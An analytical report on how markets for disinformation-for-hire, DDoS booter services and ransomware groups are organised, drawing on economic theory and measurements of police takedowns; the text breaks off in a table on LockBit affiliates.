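# The market for commercial influence operations and how generative AI changes it

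## What commercial influence operations sell and how their market could be organised

In a commercial influence operation, a private firm or freelancer covertly tries to shape opinion for a paying client. The client may want to win votes for a candidate or make people distrust a competitor's product. The seller supplies fake accounts, invented news sites, hired influencers or a whole campaign, and conceals who is paying. Journalists usually call the trade "disinformation for hire", which is a little misleading because these operations deceive people about who is speaking, and the material itself may be true.

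Nobody knows how large the trade is. Researchers at Oxford University found firms doing such work in at least 48 countries in 2020 and identified 65 companies, according to a 2021 New York Times report reprinted by the Deccan Herald. *Commercial Disinformation* (Thomas and Reyes, 2023), an explainer from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and online manipulation, puts the number of countries in 2017 at nine. These counts include only firms that somebody had exposed. Journalists and platforms were probably searching harder by 2020, which would account for an unknown part of the rise.

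Thomas and Reyes also distinguish between two kinds of business that are often both called "disinformation". The first kind works for clients, as a marketing agency does, while the second has no clients and earns money from advertising and merchandise. Owners of the second kind publish whatever attracts an audience, which may be conspiracy theories one month and cute animals the next. Only the first kind runs commercial influence operations in the sense used here, but the second sometimes sells it accounts with large followings that it would otherwise have to build itself.

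### Clients and what they pay for

Governments, parties, individual politicians and companies all buy influence operations. The cases in the Deccan Herald report range from a mayoral race in Serra, a small Brazilian city, to an agency that offered French and German influencers money to attack the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. One Ukrainian firm boosted several rival parties. *Analysing Multidisciplinary Approaches to Fight Large-Scale Digital Influence Operations* (Arroyo, Mata Milla and colleagues, 2025) adds a financial motive, since a client who has bet against a company's shares can profit from invented bad news about it. Private individuals also buy, mostly cheap services such as followers and likes.

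Governments hire contractors partly to distance themselves from influence operations. EUvsDisinfo, a European Union project that tracks disinformation, compares this to hiring mercenaries and argues that outsourcing lets states try tactics that would cause serious diplomatic trouble if their own agencies used them. Some contractors, once caught, have said that they acted without the client's knowledge or only to win future business. Clients value this deniability because outsiders can rarely disprove such claims. For the same reason, public reports identify sellers far more reliably than buyers.

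Disclosure separates ordinary public relations from covert influence operations, and many firms do both. Thomas and Reyes note that a Jakarta marketing company that ran a covert campaign defending the Indonesian government's conduct in West Papua also ran advertising for clients in the K-pop industry. A Washington communications firm openly registered as a consultant to the Bolivian government, and Stanford researchers later traced to it a network of Facebook pages that posed as Bolivian citizen groups and fact-checkers. The firm disputed that this was foreign interference.

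State propaganda agencies employ their own staff to serve the state's ends, whereas hired firms work to fulfil a contract. Thomas and Reyes argue that the contract shapes what a firm does, so a firm whose client counts posts will produce posts. EUvsDisinfo also includes among commercial operators privately owned Russian companies that push the Kremlin's line and have largely replaced the older troll factories. Such a company is legally private, but if the state is its only customer, studying it reveals little about how a market works.

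### The supply chain

A campaign needs several kinds of work, and any of them could in principle come from a different seller.

The supply chain begins with phone numbers. Most platforms require new users to enter a one-time code sent by SMS, so anyone who wants accounts in bulk needs phone numbers in bulk. Some sellers deal only in these numbers. The next stage is the accounts themselves. A seller may register thousands of blank ones, or spend months giving each a posting history and followers. Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, traced hundreds of accounts in a pro-Beijing network to a content farm in Bangladesh that had created them in bulk. The farm probably sold them to a third party, though investigators inferred the sale from the accounts and did not observe it directly.

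Accounts with no audience look lifeless, so operators can buy the appearance of one from engagement sellers, which sell likes, views, followers or comments by the unit. Producing content is separate work that includes writing posts and articles, making images and videos, and translating all of these into the audience's language. To distribute the content, operators can build websites that pose as news outlets or pay people who already have an audience. The vaccine offer to French and German influencers, for example, came with a polished three-page document that set out what to say and on which platforms.

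Planning sits above this, where somebody decides which voters to reach, with what message, and what to do when a scandal breaks. Finally, the seller reports to the client. This is the only stage at which the client learns what the money bought. According to Thomas and Reyes, the usual measures are the number of posts or websites, total followers, and interactions from other accounts.

The work becomes more political further along this chain. Spammers and people who cheat in online games can use the same kind of phone number as propagandists, but a plan for winning a particular province in a particular year is useful to only one buyer.

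### Five tests of a market

Cybercrime-as-a-service is the sale of criminal tools, access or attacks to buyers who could not produce them themselves. For example, a booter website takes a target offline for a fee, and a ransomware group lends its software to affiliates for a share of the ransom. Asking whether the influence market works the same way requires three terms that writers on the subject often conflate. Specialisation means that different sellers carry out different stages and trade with one another. Vertical integration means that one firm carries out several stages itself instead of buying them. Commoditisation means that a product is standard enough that buyers choose among sellers mainly on price.

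Specialisation does not imply commoditisation. A studio that makes only fake interview footage is a specialist, but each of its jobs is different. Commodities can also exist alongside integrated firms. A full-service firm, which plans and runs whole campaigns, may write its own material but buy its accounts from a shop. Commoditisation therefore has to be assessed separately for each stage, using five tests: whether the stage trades separately, whether the product is standard, whether sellers post a price, whether one seller can replace another, and whether the buyer can check the quality. By these tests, a thousand likes is close to a pure commodity and a covert election campaign is far from one.

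| Test | A thousand likes | A covert election campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Separately traded stage | Yes. The buyer needs nothing else from the seller | Seldom. Planning, content and distribution tend to come in one contract |
| Standard product | Nearly. Likes differ in how real the accounts behind them look | No. Each country, candidate and rival calls for different work |
| Posted price | Yes, by the unit | No. Client and firm negotiate |
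| Interchangeable sellers | Yes. The buyer can switch at the next order | Hardly. A new firm would have to learn the race halfway through it |
| Quality the buyer can check | In part. The count is visible at once, its durability only later | Barely. The client sees the posts and the result, with no way to connect them |

Even likes, which are easy to count, cannot be fully verified on delivery. A buyer can count them within minutes but cannot yet know whether the platform will delete them the following week. That risk is tolerable on a small order but makes a large one harder to justify.

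### Which stages should trade in the open

In *The Division of Labor is Limited by the Extent of the Market*, Stigler (1951) treats a firm as a bundle of separate operations, each with its own cost curve. Some operations get cheaper per unit the more a firm does of them. In a small industry, there isn't enough of this work to keep a specialist busy, so every firm does its own at a higher cost. When the industry grows, a specialist can do the work for several firms at a lower cost. At first the specialist has no rivals, but it still can't charge more than its customers would spend doing the work themselves. If the industry keeps growing, rivals enter and the operation becomes a competitive industry of its own. When the industry declines, the surviving firms take the work back.

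In Stigler's argument, whether a stage of production breaks away to specialist firms depends on total demand for that stage, whatever the source. Verifications and accounts have customers all over the internet, most of them with no interest in politics, so those stages should break away early even where the market for political campaigns is tiny. Covert campaign planning should break away last, if at all. However, in the formal model in *Market size and vertical integration* (Elberfeld, 2002), the argument holds when firms can enter freely and compete, but can reverse when entry to the market for the input is restricted. Platforms and police try to restrict that entry. Specialists also depend on economies of scale, so if a generative AI tool lets any firm write passable posts as cheaply as a specialist can, firms have no reason to keep outsourcing the writing.

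Scale explains why a specialist can exist, but not whether anyone will want to deal with one. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why so much work takes place inside firms rather than through markets, and answered that using a market has costs. The buyer has to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each purchase. When a service lasts for months, the buyer also often cannot specify in advance what the supplier should do. It then makes sense for the contract to set only limits and for the buyer to give directions as events unfold, an arrangement Coase considered something like a firm. He thought this problem was greater for services than for goods, because a contract can state the main features of goods beforehand. A party that hires help in March does not know what its accounts should be posting in October. By Coase's reasoning, campaigns should sell as open-ended engagements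 under one direction, while accounts and likes, which a buyer can describe in a line, should sell as single orders.

*Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson's Nobel lecture (2009), makes this more precise by asking what the supplier has to invest in. If the assets are generic, a simple purchase works well because either side can easily deal with someone else. If the assets are worth much more inside one relationship than outside it, buyer and supplier come to depend on each other, and a large disturbance gives each a chance to exploit the other. Doing the work in-house then becomes more attractive. A blank account is generic, but a persona that has spent a year posing as a schoolteacher in one district and arguing about one mayor is worth little to anyone else. A mass removal of accounts by the platform just before polling day would be the kind of disturbance Williamson means. This suggests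 that firms will buy blank accounts but build such personas themselves.

So far we have assumed that buyers can see the quality of what is on offer. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) works out what happens when only sellers can. Suppose the quality of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2, an owner values a car at exactly its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that. Every car ought to change hands. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so there is a single price *p*, and only owners who value their cars at less than *p* will sell. The average car on offer then has quality *p*/2 and is worth 3*p*/4 to a buyer. This is less than *p*, so no cars sell at any price. Akerlof concludes that the cost of dishonest trade generally includes the honest business it drives away, as well as the money that victims lose.

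Sellers of bulk accounts know how the accounts were created, but buyers don't. A market of anonymous sellers should therefore decline towards the worst goods unless something replaces inspection, such as a guarantee to replace failures or a reputation the seller wants to keep. Akerlof also mentions merchants who profit from their ability to tell good products from bad. This gives full-service firms a reason to exist even if every part they use is a commodity, because clients who can't judge suppliers will pay a firm to do it for them. By Akerlof's reasoning, any market that survives hidden quality should develop guarantees and middlemen.

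Planning and persuasion are harder still. Economists sort goods by when the buyer learns their quality. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give the examples of clothes, which a shopper can inspect before paying, and wine, which the buyer can judge only after drinking it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the term credence goods for a third class, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving them. Car repair is the standard example. The owner knows that the car runs again, but not whether it needed the new engine. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, show that the form of cheating depends on what the customer can verify. If the owner pays only when the car runs but cannot observe the work, the mechanic makes a small repair and bills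 for a large one. If the owner asks to see the replaced parts, the mechanic can no longer bill for work he didn't do, so he does unnecessary work instead.

The client of a covert campaign is worse off than the car owner, because an election result does not show whether the campaign had any effect. Few clients would want to take a dispute to court, where they would have to explain the contract. But they can count the seller's activity, which puts the seller in the position of the mechanic who has to show the parts. Darby and Karni's idea thus predicts that reports will measure activity and that sellers will oversupply whatever is counted under the contract. Thomas and Reyes cite scholars at the Stanford Internet Observatory who suspect that marketing firms can meet their quotas without having the impact that government clients think they have bought. Graham Brookie of the Atlantic Council's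 Digital Forensic Research Lab has warned that firms built on deceit may also bill for work they never did. Both are informed suspicions, and neither is supported by an audited contract.

In 2020 Ben Nimmo, an investigator of influence operations, published the Breakout Scale with the Brookings Institution. It sorts operations into six categories by how far they spread beyond their own accounts. A category one operation stays inside one community on one platform, while those in categories two and three spread to further communities or platforms. Operations reach category four when the mainstream media picks them up, category five when celebrities amplify them, and category six when they lead to a policy response or a call to violence. The scale measures reach, not whether anyone changed their mind, so it would resolve only part of a client's doubt about whether an operation worked. *Towards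 A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) argues that the scale will also underrate operations that work by building relationships inside a community, because they don't need wide exposure.

In the 2000s, security researchers watched public chat channels where people offered stolen card numbers and hacking services, and described a sophisticated economy of specialists. Herley and Florêncio, in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009), thought this made little sense. Card numbers sold for a tiny fraction of what a thief could supposedly take from them, and every account of the channels mentioned "rippers", who took payment and delivered nothing. They treat the rippers as a tax on each open transaction and illustrate how heavy it could be. Suppose a card number costs $3.50 and a working one yields $35 on average. A buyer who insists on doubling their money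 needs an average of $7 back per card, and will pay $3.50 even if only one card in five works. The price is therefore consistent with four in five sellers being cheats.

Anyone who can avoid such a tax does so by returning to partners who delivered last time. Herley and Florêncio infer an underground with two tiers, in which organised groups make most of the money in private while newcomers and cheats meet in the open. If the market for influence works the same way, public shops should sell goods that are easy to make and hard to profit from, while expensive work is arranged between people who already know each other. Activity and asking prices are also poor guides to income. One spam campaign sent 350 million emails and earned $2,731.88. The security company Symantec added up card numbers with a total asking price of $163 million and put their potential worth at $5.3 billion, yet none of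 the studies that Herley and Florêncio reviewed had confirmed a completed sale. Their argument is strongest for places where a cheat can change nickname and start again. Cheating should be less of a problem for buyers of likes than it was for buyers of stolen cards, because a cautious buyer can place a small order first and count the likes that arrive.

### Two views of the trade

On one view, influence has already become a modular criminal service. Gouliev (2026) puts this most strongly in *Disinformation-as-a-Service*, published in a European police research journal, which concludes that influence operations trade as "modular services" on infrastructure that comes from cybercrime. The study examined more than 25 marketplaces on the open web and 15 on the dark web, and found engagement, amplification and targeting for sale. It also followed Doppelgänger, a campaign whose state-linked operators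 relied on cloned news sites, ad-tracking software and "bulletproof" hosting from providers that ignore complaints. The participants Arroyo and colleagues describe include technical experts who rent out bots, hosting providers, strategists who write the narratives, and troll farms that spread them. Some sellers charge a monthly subscription and others take a share of the client's gains. Arroyo and colleagues argue that buyers no longer need much skill or organisation because they can get ready-made kits.

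This evidence varies in quality. The marketplace survey shows that the parts are for sale, which meets the first of the five tests and perhaps the third, but it is open to Herley and Florêncio's objection that advertisements don't show how much people buy. The Doppelgänger case shows operators using the kind of tools and hosting that cybercriminals use, but by Gouliev's description the operators assembled and maintained the network themselves. Arroyo and colleagues offer a framework based on earlier literature, with no new measurements of the market.

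Interviews with the workers support the opposing view. Jonathan Corpus Ong and Jason Cabañes, two media scholars, spent twelve months on interviews and online observation in the Philippines for *Architects of Networked Disinformation* (2018). They found a professional hierarchy headed by advertising and public relations strategists. These strategists held corporate jobs and kept political clients "on the side", according to GMA News' *'Chief architects' of fake news in PHL come from PR, ad industry*. Each strategist agreed the aims with the politician, then assembled a team of anonymous influencers and fake-account operators. In an article for the news site Rappler, Ong and Cabañes describe strategists arriving with "brand bibles" and campaign objectives, the usual tools of their commercial work. They had built online followings for phone companies, household brands and celebrities, and political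 clients were buying that track record. A chapter of *Digital Hate* traces the supply of labour to the same industry, where insecure creative jobs leave workers liable to slip into disinformation work.

The Philippine hierarchy does not resemble a shop, but the evidence for it comes from only six executives, five influencers and nine account operators, according to Coconuts' *Advertising and PR executives are leading the Philippines’ troll armies*. It also describes one country some years before language models could write a convincing post. *Demystifying disinformation shadow economies* (Ong and Tapsell, 2022) later looked at Indonesia alongside the Philippines and referred to work models in the plural, so the Philippine hierarchy may not apply elsewhere.

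Each camp also tends to find what its method can reach. Researchers who collect marketplace listings will see modules with prices, while those who gain a strategist's trust and meet the team through them will see a trade that runs on trust. The vocabulary is also inconsistent. Harsin (2024), in *Three Critiques of Disinformation (For-Hire) Scholarship*, complains that the field defines disinformation itself in contradictory ways. "As a service" can mean that a client can hire a firm to run everything, as when EUvsDisinfo describes complete campaign packages, or that the parts trade separately. A market that sold only complete packages would fit the first meaning but would not be modular.

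The two views conflict less than they seem to when compared stage by stage. Both could be right if strategists with long client lists buy accounts and likes from strangers, roughly as Stigler and Williamson would lead one to expect. The views do conflict over the middle of the chain (content, personas and distribution) and over whether an unskilled buyer could put the parts together without a strategist. The answer matters for efforts to disrupt the trade. If many campaigns use the same few suppliers of numbers and accounts, closing one supplier raises costs for all of them. But if the scarce input is a strategist whom politicians trust, the campaigns will continue however many suppliers are closed.

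## Economic measurements of the booter market

Booters sell denial-of-service attacks, which knock a website or home connection offline by flooding it with traffic. Many customers are teenagers who want to disconnect an opponent in an online game. Researchers know this trade unusually well because several booters' databases have leaked, police have shared data with academics, and the attacks leave traces that outsiders can count. Researchers can therefore study how a commoditised criminal service makes money and what happens when someone tries to shut it down.

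### How a booter works as a business

A customer registers on a booter's website, buys a subscription, enters the target's address and picks an attack from a menu. *Stress Testing the Booters* (Karami, Park and McCoy, 2015) found that a month usually cost between $10 and $300. Basic plans typically capped each attack at ten minutes. More expensive plans allowed longer attacks and more of them at once, but even the cheapest let customers attack as often as they liked. The researchers bought the cheapest month from 15 booters, at prices from $2.50 to $18.99, and aimed the attacks at their own server.

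A booter's main cost is renting servers. These send small requests to misconfigured machines, which send much larger replies to the victim, so a booter needs little bandwidth of its own. Karami and colleagues put the price of a suitable dedicated server at $300 to $500 a month. Such hosting has its own market. *A Bulletproof Business* (2026), a study of server and hosting adverts on Telegram, found that about 58% of the messages in one busy community concerned this kind of infrastructure.

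Booters also need a way to take payments and someone to deal with customers who can't get the service to work. When a site goes down, operators often add free days to everyone's subscription, as a legitimate internet company might.

Some booters have almost no equipment. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, describe larger booters selling capacity to smaller ones through APIs, which let one program send orders to another. The smaller booter finds customers and passes on their orders. Collier, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, quote a provider who said that "70% of my power comes from other sites". When police seized dozens of booters in 2022 and 2023, Vu and colleagues logged the automated orders that kept arriving, and ten suppliers accounted for 97% of them. Some of these orders may have come from heavy users rather than resellers,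 but the pattern is still consistent with Stigler's prediction that many small retailers would rely on a few specialists for the part of the work that gets cheaper with scale.

### Revenue and customers

Karami and colleagues studied the accounts of three booters. They used leaked databases from Asylum Stresser and Lizard Stresser. The third booter, which they call VDO, displayed its users and attacks publicly, and they copied the data every ten minutes.

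| Booter | Period | Registered users | Paying customers | Revenue | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asylum Stresser | 18 months to March 2013 | 26,075 | 3,963 | $35,382 | 483,373 |
| Lizard Stresser | Two weeks from late December 2014 | 12,935 | 176 | $3,368 | 15,998 |
| VDO | Eight weeks to early February 2015 | 11,975 | 2,779 | $52,773 (estimate) | 138,010 |

Asylum earned about $9 per paying customer over the 18 months, or roughly seven cents per attack. Its income grew from $500 a month to more than $3,000, and nearly half came from renewals. VDO earned much more, almost $25,000 a month. That estimate is its number of paying customers multiplied by $18.99, the price of its cheapest plan, so it is probably too low if some customers renewed or bought a more expensive plan.

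Nearly half a million attacks brought in about as much as one modest salary, which fits Herley and Florêncio's warning that activity is a poor guide to income. A few booters earned far more. The journalist Brian Krebs reported that one, vDOS, had made more than $600,000 in two years. But Vu and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, describe most booters' revenues as trivial.

### Cutting off payments

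Asylum took 99.4% of its revenue through PayPal. In 2014 Karami and colleagues tested how much this dependence mattered. They watched 23 booters for about six weeks, then began reporting the booters' accounts to PayPal, which investigated and froze them along with any money inside. The average lifespan of an account fell from about eight days to about three. The share of booters that were online and able to take PayPal fell from 70–80% to around half within two days, and later mostly stayed between 10% and 30%. Seven of the 23 shut down.

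The study had no comparison group of booters that nobody reported, and small booters often fail anyway, so PayPal may not have caused all seven closures. But some operators blamed PayPal, and one complained of having to pay for servers with their own money. Most of the surviving booters switched to other payment methods such as Bitcoin.

Few customers seem to have followed them. Lizard Stresser accepted only Bitcoin, and fewer than 2% of its registered users ever paid, compared with 15% at Asylum and 23% at VDO. This comparison is weak because press coverage had drawn many curious people to Lizard Stresser. Brunt and colleagues later found better evidence at vDOS, where only 11% of customers who had paid by PayPal switched to Bitcoin. Even then, vDOS probably remained profitable. People who spend ten or twenty dollars to win a game will not put up with much inconvenience, so a booter's payment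 channel is more vulnerable than its servers.

### What police action achieved up to 2019

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) measured whether arrests, sentences, seizures and police advertising reduced the number of attacks. It used five years of records from honeypots, decoy machines that pose as the misconfigured servers booters exploit and record who is attacked. It also used the running totals of attacks that booters publish on their own sites. Booters have a reason to inflate these totals, but the figures from the ten most active booters showed no sign of fabrication in statistical tests. Many smaller booters' figures were too erratic to test. The totals also fell at the same times as the honeypot counts.

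The researchers then modelled weekly attacks in the honeypot data from June 2016 to April 2019. They used negative binomial regression, a method for counts that vary more than independent random events would. In simplified form, the model is:

log(expected attacks in week *t*) = constant + 0.010*t* + month effect + Easter effect + intervention effects

The second term means that attacks grew by about 1% a week. Each intervention has a variable that equals one in the weeks it affects and zero otherwise, so its coefficient *b* multiplies the expected number of attacks in those weeks by *e*^*b*. For the FBI's action in December 2018, *b* was −0.393, and *e*^−0.393 is about 0.68, so attacks were 32% lower than they would otherwise have been.

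Five interventions coincided with significant falls in attacks worldwide. The last column shows the size of each fall multiplied by its duration, which gives a rough total of the attacks avoided, measured in weeks of normal activity.

| Intervention | Fall in attacks | Duration | Weeks of attacks avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter section (October 2016) | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
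| A man is sentenced over vDOS (December 2017) | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| Police seize Webstresser, then the largest booter (April 2018) | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| Sentencing over the Mirai attack software, and other events (October 2018) | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
| The FBI seizes 15 domains and announces three arrests (December 2018) | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |

Closing the place where customers found and compared booters prevented about six times as many attacks as seizing the largest booter. Collier and colleagues found no consistent effect from court cases. Other disruptions were under way during the Mirai sentencing, and several other sentences had no detectable effect.

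The small error margins understate the uncertainty in these results. The researchers looked for periods when attacks fell well below the model's prediction and then matched them to known events. Police and courts acted so often in those three years that a chance dip would often have fallen close to an event that seemed to explain it. The differences between countries make coincidence less likely. After the Webstresser seizure, attacks on the United States fell by 24%, while attacks on the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation, rose by 146%, apparently in revenge.

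The advertising campaign offers a better comparison. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent only a few thousand pounds on Google adverts telling people in the UK who searched for booters that these attacks are illegal. Attacks on UK targets had been growing steadily but stopped growing during the campaign. On an index set to 100 in June 2016, the slope of the UK trend fell from 3.2 during 2017 to −0.1 during the campaign, while the US slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8. Attackers tend to pick victims in their own country, so the United States is a reasonable stand-in for what would have happened in Britain without the adverts, though this compares only two countries. Growth resumed a few months after the adverts ended, and Vu and colleagues report that similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

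Seizures can also change who controls the market. Before December 2018, three large booters competed with many small ones. The FBI closed two of the three, and the third came to account for about 60% of the attacks that booters reported.

### The 2022 and 2023 seizures

On 14 December 2022 the FBI, working with British and Dutch police, seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. In May 2023 it seized 13 more, belonging to 11 booters, nine of which had already lost domains in December. Vu and colleagues, some of whom had helped police choose the targets, tracked the effects using two honeypot networks, attack alerts from the security company NETSCOUT and the booters' own attack counts.

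Of the 48 booters seized in the first wave, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 in the second wave returned, after a median of 42 hours. Most reappeared under nearly the same name, but the new sites drew 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones.

Attacks recovered much faster than visits. Vu and colleagues put the fall in attacks after the first wave at 20–40% and its duration at six weeks at most. Their regression coefficients imply a slightly wider range, from about 13% in the booters' own totals to 43% in one honeypot network. These figures may overstate the effect of the police action, because attacks often dip around Christmas. Two of the four datasets also show a significant drop at Christmas 2021, when there was no comparable takedown. The second wave had no significant effect in any of the four datasets.

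If the returning sites had lost most of their visitors, somebody else must have been carrying out the attacks. The two largest booters, which reported more than half of all self-reported attacks, survived both waves but grew no faster than before. The recovery in the self-reported figures came from new small booters. Some customers may also have moved to other kinds of attack. Either way, demand continued after police removed suppliers, and new suppliers could enter the market cheaply.

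The National Crime Agency also set up fake booters, which let people register and then warned them that they had been dealing with the police. In Akerlof's terms, the agency was deliberately adding lemons to the market so that buyers would trust real booters less. The sites attracted 7,001 visits in two months and then drew little traffic. Forum users warned each other about them, and Vu and colleagues found that users there were less likely than five years earlier to think that booters were legal or that police would ignore them. Vu and colleagues could not separate the effect of the fake sites from that of the seizures and arrests.

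Police have continued to seize booters, including another 27 in December 2024. In September 2026, the US Justice Department took down NightmareStresser. *FBI takes down one of the longest-running DDoS-for-hire services* (Markovic, 2026) links it to hundreds of thousands of attacks, and *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* (Greig, 2026) reports that it had more than 550,000 users and charged from €25 to €19,999. The department had already seized one of its domains in 2022, but the business survived for almost four more years.

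### The people who keep booters running

Operators have to rebuild a booter each time it goes down. Collier and colleagues argued in 2020 that cybercrime services depend on this kind of work, and that researchers had overlooked it because it is dull. When criminals wrote their own tools, each needed some skill. Once they can rent the tools, a few people's equipment serves thousands of customers, and most of the remaining work is upkeep: renting and configuring servers, finding a new host after the last one bans them, and answering complaints. The largest booters run dozens of servers.

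The study draws on eleven interviews with people who ran booters, along with posts from forums and chat channels. Competent server managers were scarce, and a booter that loses one can quickly lose its reputation and then its customers. The work also earns little respect among hackers. One provider who quit after almost a year said it "wasn't challenging enough at all". Collier and colleagues conclude that police should try to make the job more tedious. On this view, a seizure still helps even if the booter recovers in two days, because it wears down the administrator's patience.

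Later evidence supports only part of this. Nearly half of the booters seized in December 2022 never returned, as the argument would predict. But among those that did, the median time from registering a new domain to having a working site fell from eight hours in the first wave to two in the second, although these samples are small. Repetition seems to have made rebuilding routine for the operators who stayed. Boredom is also hard to separate from fear and low pay. One operator who wanted to leave after the first wave called the income risky and unsustainable, and an income like Asylum's leaves little for a team after it pays for its servers.

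The evidence is stronger for the claim that many booters rely on a few administrators. Several small booters vanished when police seized Webstresser, probably because it had been carrying out their attacks, and the API records from 2022 and 2023 show similar concentration. A market with dozens of interchangeable storefronts can therefore still depend on a handful of people.

### Booters as a parallel to bought engagement

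Booters come close to passing all five market tests. Attacks are sold separately, since a buyer needs nothing else from the seller, and attack capacity is also sold wholesale. Booters list their prices on their websites. The product is fairly standard because sellers describe it in the same few terms, such as minutes per attack and number of simultaneous attacks, and often carry out attacks by the same means. Of the misconfigured time servers that Karami and colleagues saw booters exploit, 42% were used by more than one booter.

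It is less clear whether customers treat sellers as interchangeable. Vu and colleagues found that about a quarter of the visitors to seized booters tried at least one other seized site, but they could not see visits to booters that police had missed. Prices also varied more than they would in a pure commodity market. VDO charged over seven times as much as the cheapest booter in the sample and still attracted thousands of customers. It had unusually good reviews, so buyers were probably paying for reliability.

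Booters do best on quality because buyers can see whether an attack works. A player who attacks an opponent sees the opponent drop out of the game. Buyers still cannot know whether the booter will be working next week, but a month of service costs little, and disappointed buyers can switch when it ends.

Booters are the closest criminal parallel to engagement sellers because both let an unskilled buyer order a simple, countable product from a website at a posted price and see quickly whether it has arrived. If the parallel holds, engagement sellers should also earn little per order, depend on convenient payment methods and come back quickly after a takedown.

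The booter market differs from the market for likes in what the buyer ultimately wants. An attack only has to work for a few minutes to give the buyer what they paid for. Likes have to survive the platform's later clean-ups, and a political client wants them only to make a candidate look popular or to push a post in front of real people. The client can count the likes without learning whether either happened. Police could also seize booters' domains because running a booter is a crime in most countries, whereas a shop that sells likes may be breaking only a platform's rules.

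## Studies of ransomware groups and criminal marketplaces

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attackers can charge for the key. Many groups also copy the files first and threaten to publish them, so they can still extort victims who have good backups. A booter sells a small, finished attack to anyone with ten dollars, but an attack on a company's network takes more skills than most criminals have, and several people who have never met may carry it out together. Ransomware is therefore the obvious comparison for more elaborate influence operations, in which a client buys a whole campaign rather than a batch of likes.

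### Who does what

*Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) describes how ransomware work is divided between operators and affiliates. Operators develop the ransomware, recruit affiliates, and run the sites where victims pay and where the group publishes the data of those who don't. Affiliates license the software for a fee or a share of the ransom. They find a victim, get into its network, copy and encrypt the files, and usually negotiate the payment.

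Affiliates can also buy access to company networks from initial access brokers, who break in and sell the entry. FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025), which draws on reports that financial institutions file with the US Treasury, notes that different ransomware groups used some of the same brokers. *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*, a report by the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis, found that brokers also often buy access from each other.

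After a victim pays, the criminals have to convert the cryptocurrency into spendable money. Launderers and lightly regulated exchanges handle much of this, but criminals don't always use them. Gray and colleagues traced $4.3 million from wallets linked to the ransomware group Conti to Gemini, an American exchange that checks its customers' identities.

Ransomware groups differ in how they divide work between operators and affiliates. LockBit, for several years the most active group, left negotiations and payments to its affiliates, according to Sophos' *LockBit in action*. Conti kept more of the work in-house and had its own negotiators.

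### Splitting a ransom

Bitcoin transactions are public, so researchers can see how criminal partners divide money. Gray and colleagues examined 32 addresses that had received ransoms for Conti. From 17 of them, the money went directly to two wallets in exact proportions, which the researchers interpret as the group's share and the affiliate's. The group's share ranged from 5% to 40%, and at nine addresses it was 20%. In one case, 22 bitcoin was split into 5.5 for the group and 16.5 for the affiliate.

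Suppose a victim pays $150,000. This was the median ransom in the second quarter of 2026 among clients of Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to attacks, according to its report *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). If the operators take their usual 20%, they receive $30,000 and the affiliate receives $120,000. The affiliate may have bought access to the network from a broker. The average price of such access in early 2026 was $439, according to figures from the security firm Darkweb IQ cited by Chainalysis. Even if the affiliate paid ten times that for control of a large company's systems, the broker would have earned less than 3% of the ransom. The operators and the affiliate then each have to pay for laundering out of their own shares.

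Affiliates probably receive a large share because of their skill and the risk they take. An affiliate can spend weeks on a victim who never pays, while the operators can supply the same software to another affiliate at little extra cost.

### Conti's payroll

Conti also had a large salaried staff. In February 2022, in response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a Ukrainian researcher leaked more than 168,000 of the group's internal messages. Gray and colleagues read them and labelled every Bitcoin address in them by its use, such as wages or expenses.

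A manager known as mango sent the group's leader a monthly budget of $146,294 for 81 people, about $1,800 each. It included $97,447 for a main team of 52 and $23,347 for 16 reverse engineers. The budget seems to cover only part of the organisation. Some people earned far more, including a manager called tramp, whose known addresses received $1.2 million.

Conti recruited programmers, testers and administrators through ordinary Russian job sites, and recruiters were vague about what the company did. Some employees wondered why they had to take their pay in cryptocurrency and why nobody would tell them their employer's name. The people at the centre of the message network were mostly managers who approved expenses, paid wages and chased developers about bugs. This work resembles the maintenance that Collier and colleagues found behind booters, but on a much larger scale.

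The group's accounts are harder to interpret. Gray and colleagues identified $77.9 million in income for Conti and $31.2 million in expenses, but the income figure counts whole ransoms, including whatever went to affiliates. If the group had kept only 20% of each ransom, its share would have been about $15.6 million, half its recorded expenses. The study probably missed much of the income, though, since Chainalysis put Conti's takings at $180 million in 2021 alone. Conti also had money left over from Ryuk, an earlier ransomware operation run by the same people, and it may have kept some ransoms whole, since 15 of the 32 payment addresses showed no split.

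Conti paid wages for development and administration, where a manager has to keep deciding what needs doing next, as one would expect from Coase's argument about open-ended services. It shared the proceeds of attacks, where the result is a sum of money. A group that sells "ransomware as a service" can still be organized internally as a fairly conventional firm.

Conti also had the labour troubles of a conventional firm. A disgruntled affiliate leaked its training materials in August 2021. In one exchange, a developer reminded someone who was probably an affiliate that Conti did not attack healthcare. The person replied that the target, a sports treatment centre, had no resuscitation unit and was insured. Despite this stated rule, Conti attacked Ireland's national health service.

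### LockBit's affiliates

In February 2024, police from several countries seized LockBit's servers in Operation Cronos. The records gave police an unusually complete picture of how affiliates fared, and the National Crime Agency published figures on this in *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*.

| LockBit affiliates up to February 2024 | Number |
|---|---|
| Identified by police | 194 |
| Built an attack | 148 |
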